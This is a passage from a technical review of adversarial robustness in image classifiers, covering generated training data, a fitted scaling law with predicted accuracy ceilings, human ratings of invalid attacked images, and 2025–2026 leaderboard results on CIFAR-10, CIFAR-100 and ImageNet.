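The diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 images that the classifier would otherwise have used. This matters for the sample-size account because the Gaussian lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning method, including one that first trains an image generator. With a larger network and 50 million generated images, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The original 50,000 images therefore contain enough information for at least 70% robust accuracy, and earlier results were much lower because of how training used the images. The experiments support the narrower claim that adversarial training overfits when it reuses too few distinct images. The lower bound also does not cover learners with built-in knowledge of images, some of which may come from the design of a diffusion model.

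On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained without generated images had 21.56% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%. When the generator was instead trained on the full ImageNet, of which TinyImageNet is a subset, robust accuracy rose to 31.30%. Most of the gain in this test therefore came from information outside the original training set.

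The quality of the generated images also matters. Researchers measure it by FID, a distance between the distributions of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. The CIFAR-10 network reached 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with a million images of FID 35.5, and 63.4% with images of FID 1.8. A generator can also help in a way unrelated to sample size. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that aligning a classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model improves adversarial training beyond what generated images achieve.

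### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing each image about once. They fitted the TRADES loss on attacked CIFAR-10 test images with a formula borrowed from research on language models. For W weights, n images and a perfect generator, it is

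$$\text{loss}=\frac{6.69}{W^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{n^{0.23}}+0.48 .$$

For a generator with FID F, the constant 9.89 shrinks by a factor of (1 + F)^0.28 and the floor of 0.48 grows by a factor of (1 + F)^0.16. Poorer images therefore help less and leave a higher loss that scaling cannot remove. A second fit estimates robust accuracy under PGD as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. The table gives predictions from both fits for the largest network in the study, starting with the best generator (FID 1.65).

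| Weights | Images | FID | Predicted robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 71.0 |
| 3.16 billion | 100 million | 1.65 | 72.9 |
| 316 million | 1 billion | 1.65 | 74.3 |
| 316 million | 100 million | 0 | 74.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 83.7 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 89.8 |

Ten times as many weights would add about two points, and ten times as many images would add more than three. These gains are slow but steady, which limits how far the exponential lower bound can describe natural images. Shrinking the size term tenfold takes about 15,000 times as many weights, whereas the classical rule of approximation theory gives a factor of 10^3,072 for an arbitrary function of 3,072 variables with one well-behaved derivative.

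The formula cannot rule out the exponential bound as an explanation for some of the error. Any error that only an astronomically large network could remove would look constant across the sizes in the study, so the fit would include it in the floor. The important test is therefore whether the floor has another cause.

Size was not the main limit on earlier networks either. Wang and colleagues trained a network of 267 million weights, but the law predicts that a smaller network trained on more images would be more robust for the same amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used that amount to train a network of 79 million weights, which reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a percentage point more than the larger network.

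The exponent on n does not separate the effect of more images from that of longer training, because the network sees each image about once. The runs of Wang and colleagues separate the two in part. At 400 epochs, going from 500,000 to 50 million images added only 1.5 points, partly because a run of that length can use at most 14 million generated images. With 20 million images, training for six times as many epochs added almost four points. Beyond half a million images, much of the apparent benefit of data may come from training longer without overfitting.

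Training on each image only once also prevents a network from memorizing images slowly over many epochs. The robust error that remains comes mostly from underfitting. Theories of robust overfitting do not address this error, which still affects more than a quarter of the test set.

### The ceiling and invalid images

Under the fitted law, robust accuracy would reach only about 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current high-end graphics processors. Under the law, the best use of that much computation would be to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images.

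To find out where the floor comes from, they examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack succeeded against their best network. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the clean ones. Human accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked images. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

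They call an attacked image invalid unless at least two of the four raters, or one human with high confidence, gave the original label. Under this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the perturbation had created a recognizable object of another class, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

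So something other than network size causes the floor, which leaves less room for error that only an exponentially large network could remove. The evidence is only suggestive, because the raters were three colleagues who knew the dataset. The attacks also targeted the network, so an attack aimed at people might fool them more often. The predicted ceiling depends on the formula too. Another version fitted in the same study has a loss floor of 0.52, which converts to 86.8% accuracy. Both ceilings come from extrapolating the conversion from loss to accuracy far beyond the networks used to fit it.

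The invalid images also weaken the assumption in several theories that the classes lie more than 2ε apart. If a perturbation within ε can make people see a horse as a dog, the classes as people understand them are not separated at this radius, even though the images that Yang and colleagues measured are. A classifier that kept the original label on such images would be robust by the benchmark's definition, although people would judge the label wrong.

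### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 366 million weights, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. In April 2026 it still ranked first on RobustBench, the leaderboard the field uses for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MeanSparse, a later modification of the same network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowers this to 73.10%, so it ranks second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, uses the AutoAttack figure and therefore lists MeanSparse as the most robust model.

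Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% for a large vision transformer, with 95.76% clean accuracy. That is their own measurement, and the leaderboard's top three do not include the model. Their experiments show how size and training length combine, with generated images making up most of every batch:

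| Network | Epochs | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 (smaller) | 2,000 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97 |

At equal training length, the larger network scored 0.9 points higher, and tripling the length gained the smaller one 1.2 points. The last row is 2.8 points above the second, but it changes both size and length, so it does not show how much of that gain a smaller increase in length would have given, or whether the smaller network would have matched the larger one. Wu and colleagues tested the final checkpoint without early stopping. They do not report the best checkpoint, but a decline as large as the one Rice and colleagues found would have been hard to miss at 75%. Architecture also matters, since ViT-B/2 outperformed the Wide ResNet with about a third of its weights.

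On CIFAR-100, the 42.67% of Wang and colleagues was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%.

Progress on ImageNet, where the standard radius is 4/255, is harder to determine. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) cited a Swin-B transformer's 47.42% accuracy under AutoAttack as a very promising result. Bunzel's 30 ImageNet models, which include older and weaker ones, average 46.69%. A figure caption in Bunzel's paper gives their range as 26% to 64%, but the upper end is uncertain because the matching caption for CIFAR-10 contradicts the paper's text.

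ImageNet results also provide little evidence about the effect of size alone, because larger networks are usually trained for longer and with stronger augmentation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four robust networks to generate its test images. The ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and a different optimizer from the other three, which trained for 300 epochs with heavier augmentation. Testing the capacity theories on ImageNet would require training networks of several sizes with one recipe and reporting the best and the last checkpoint for each.
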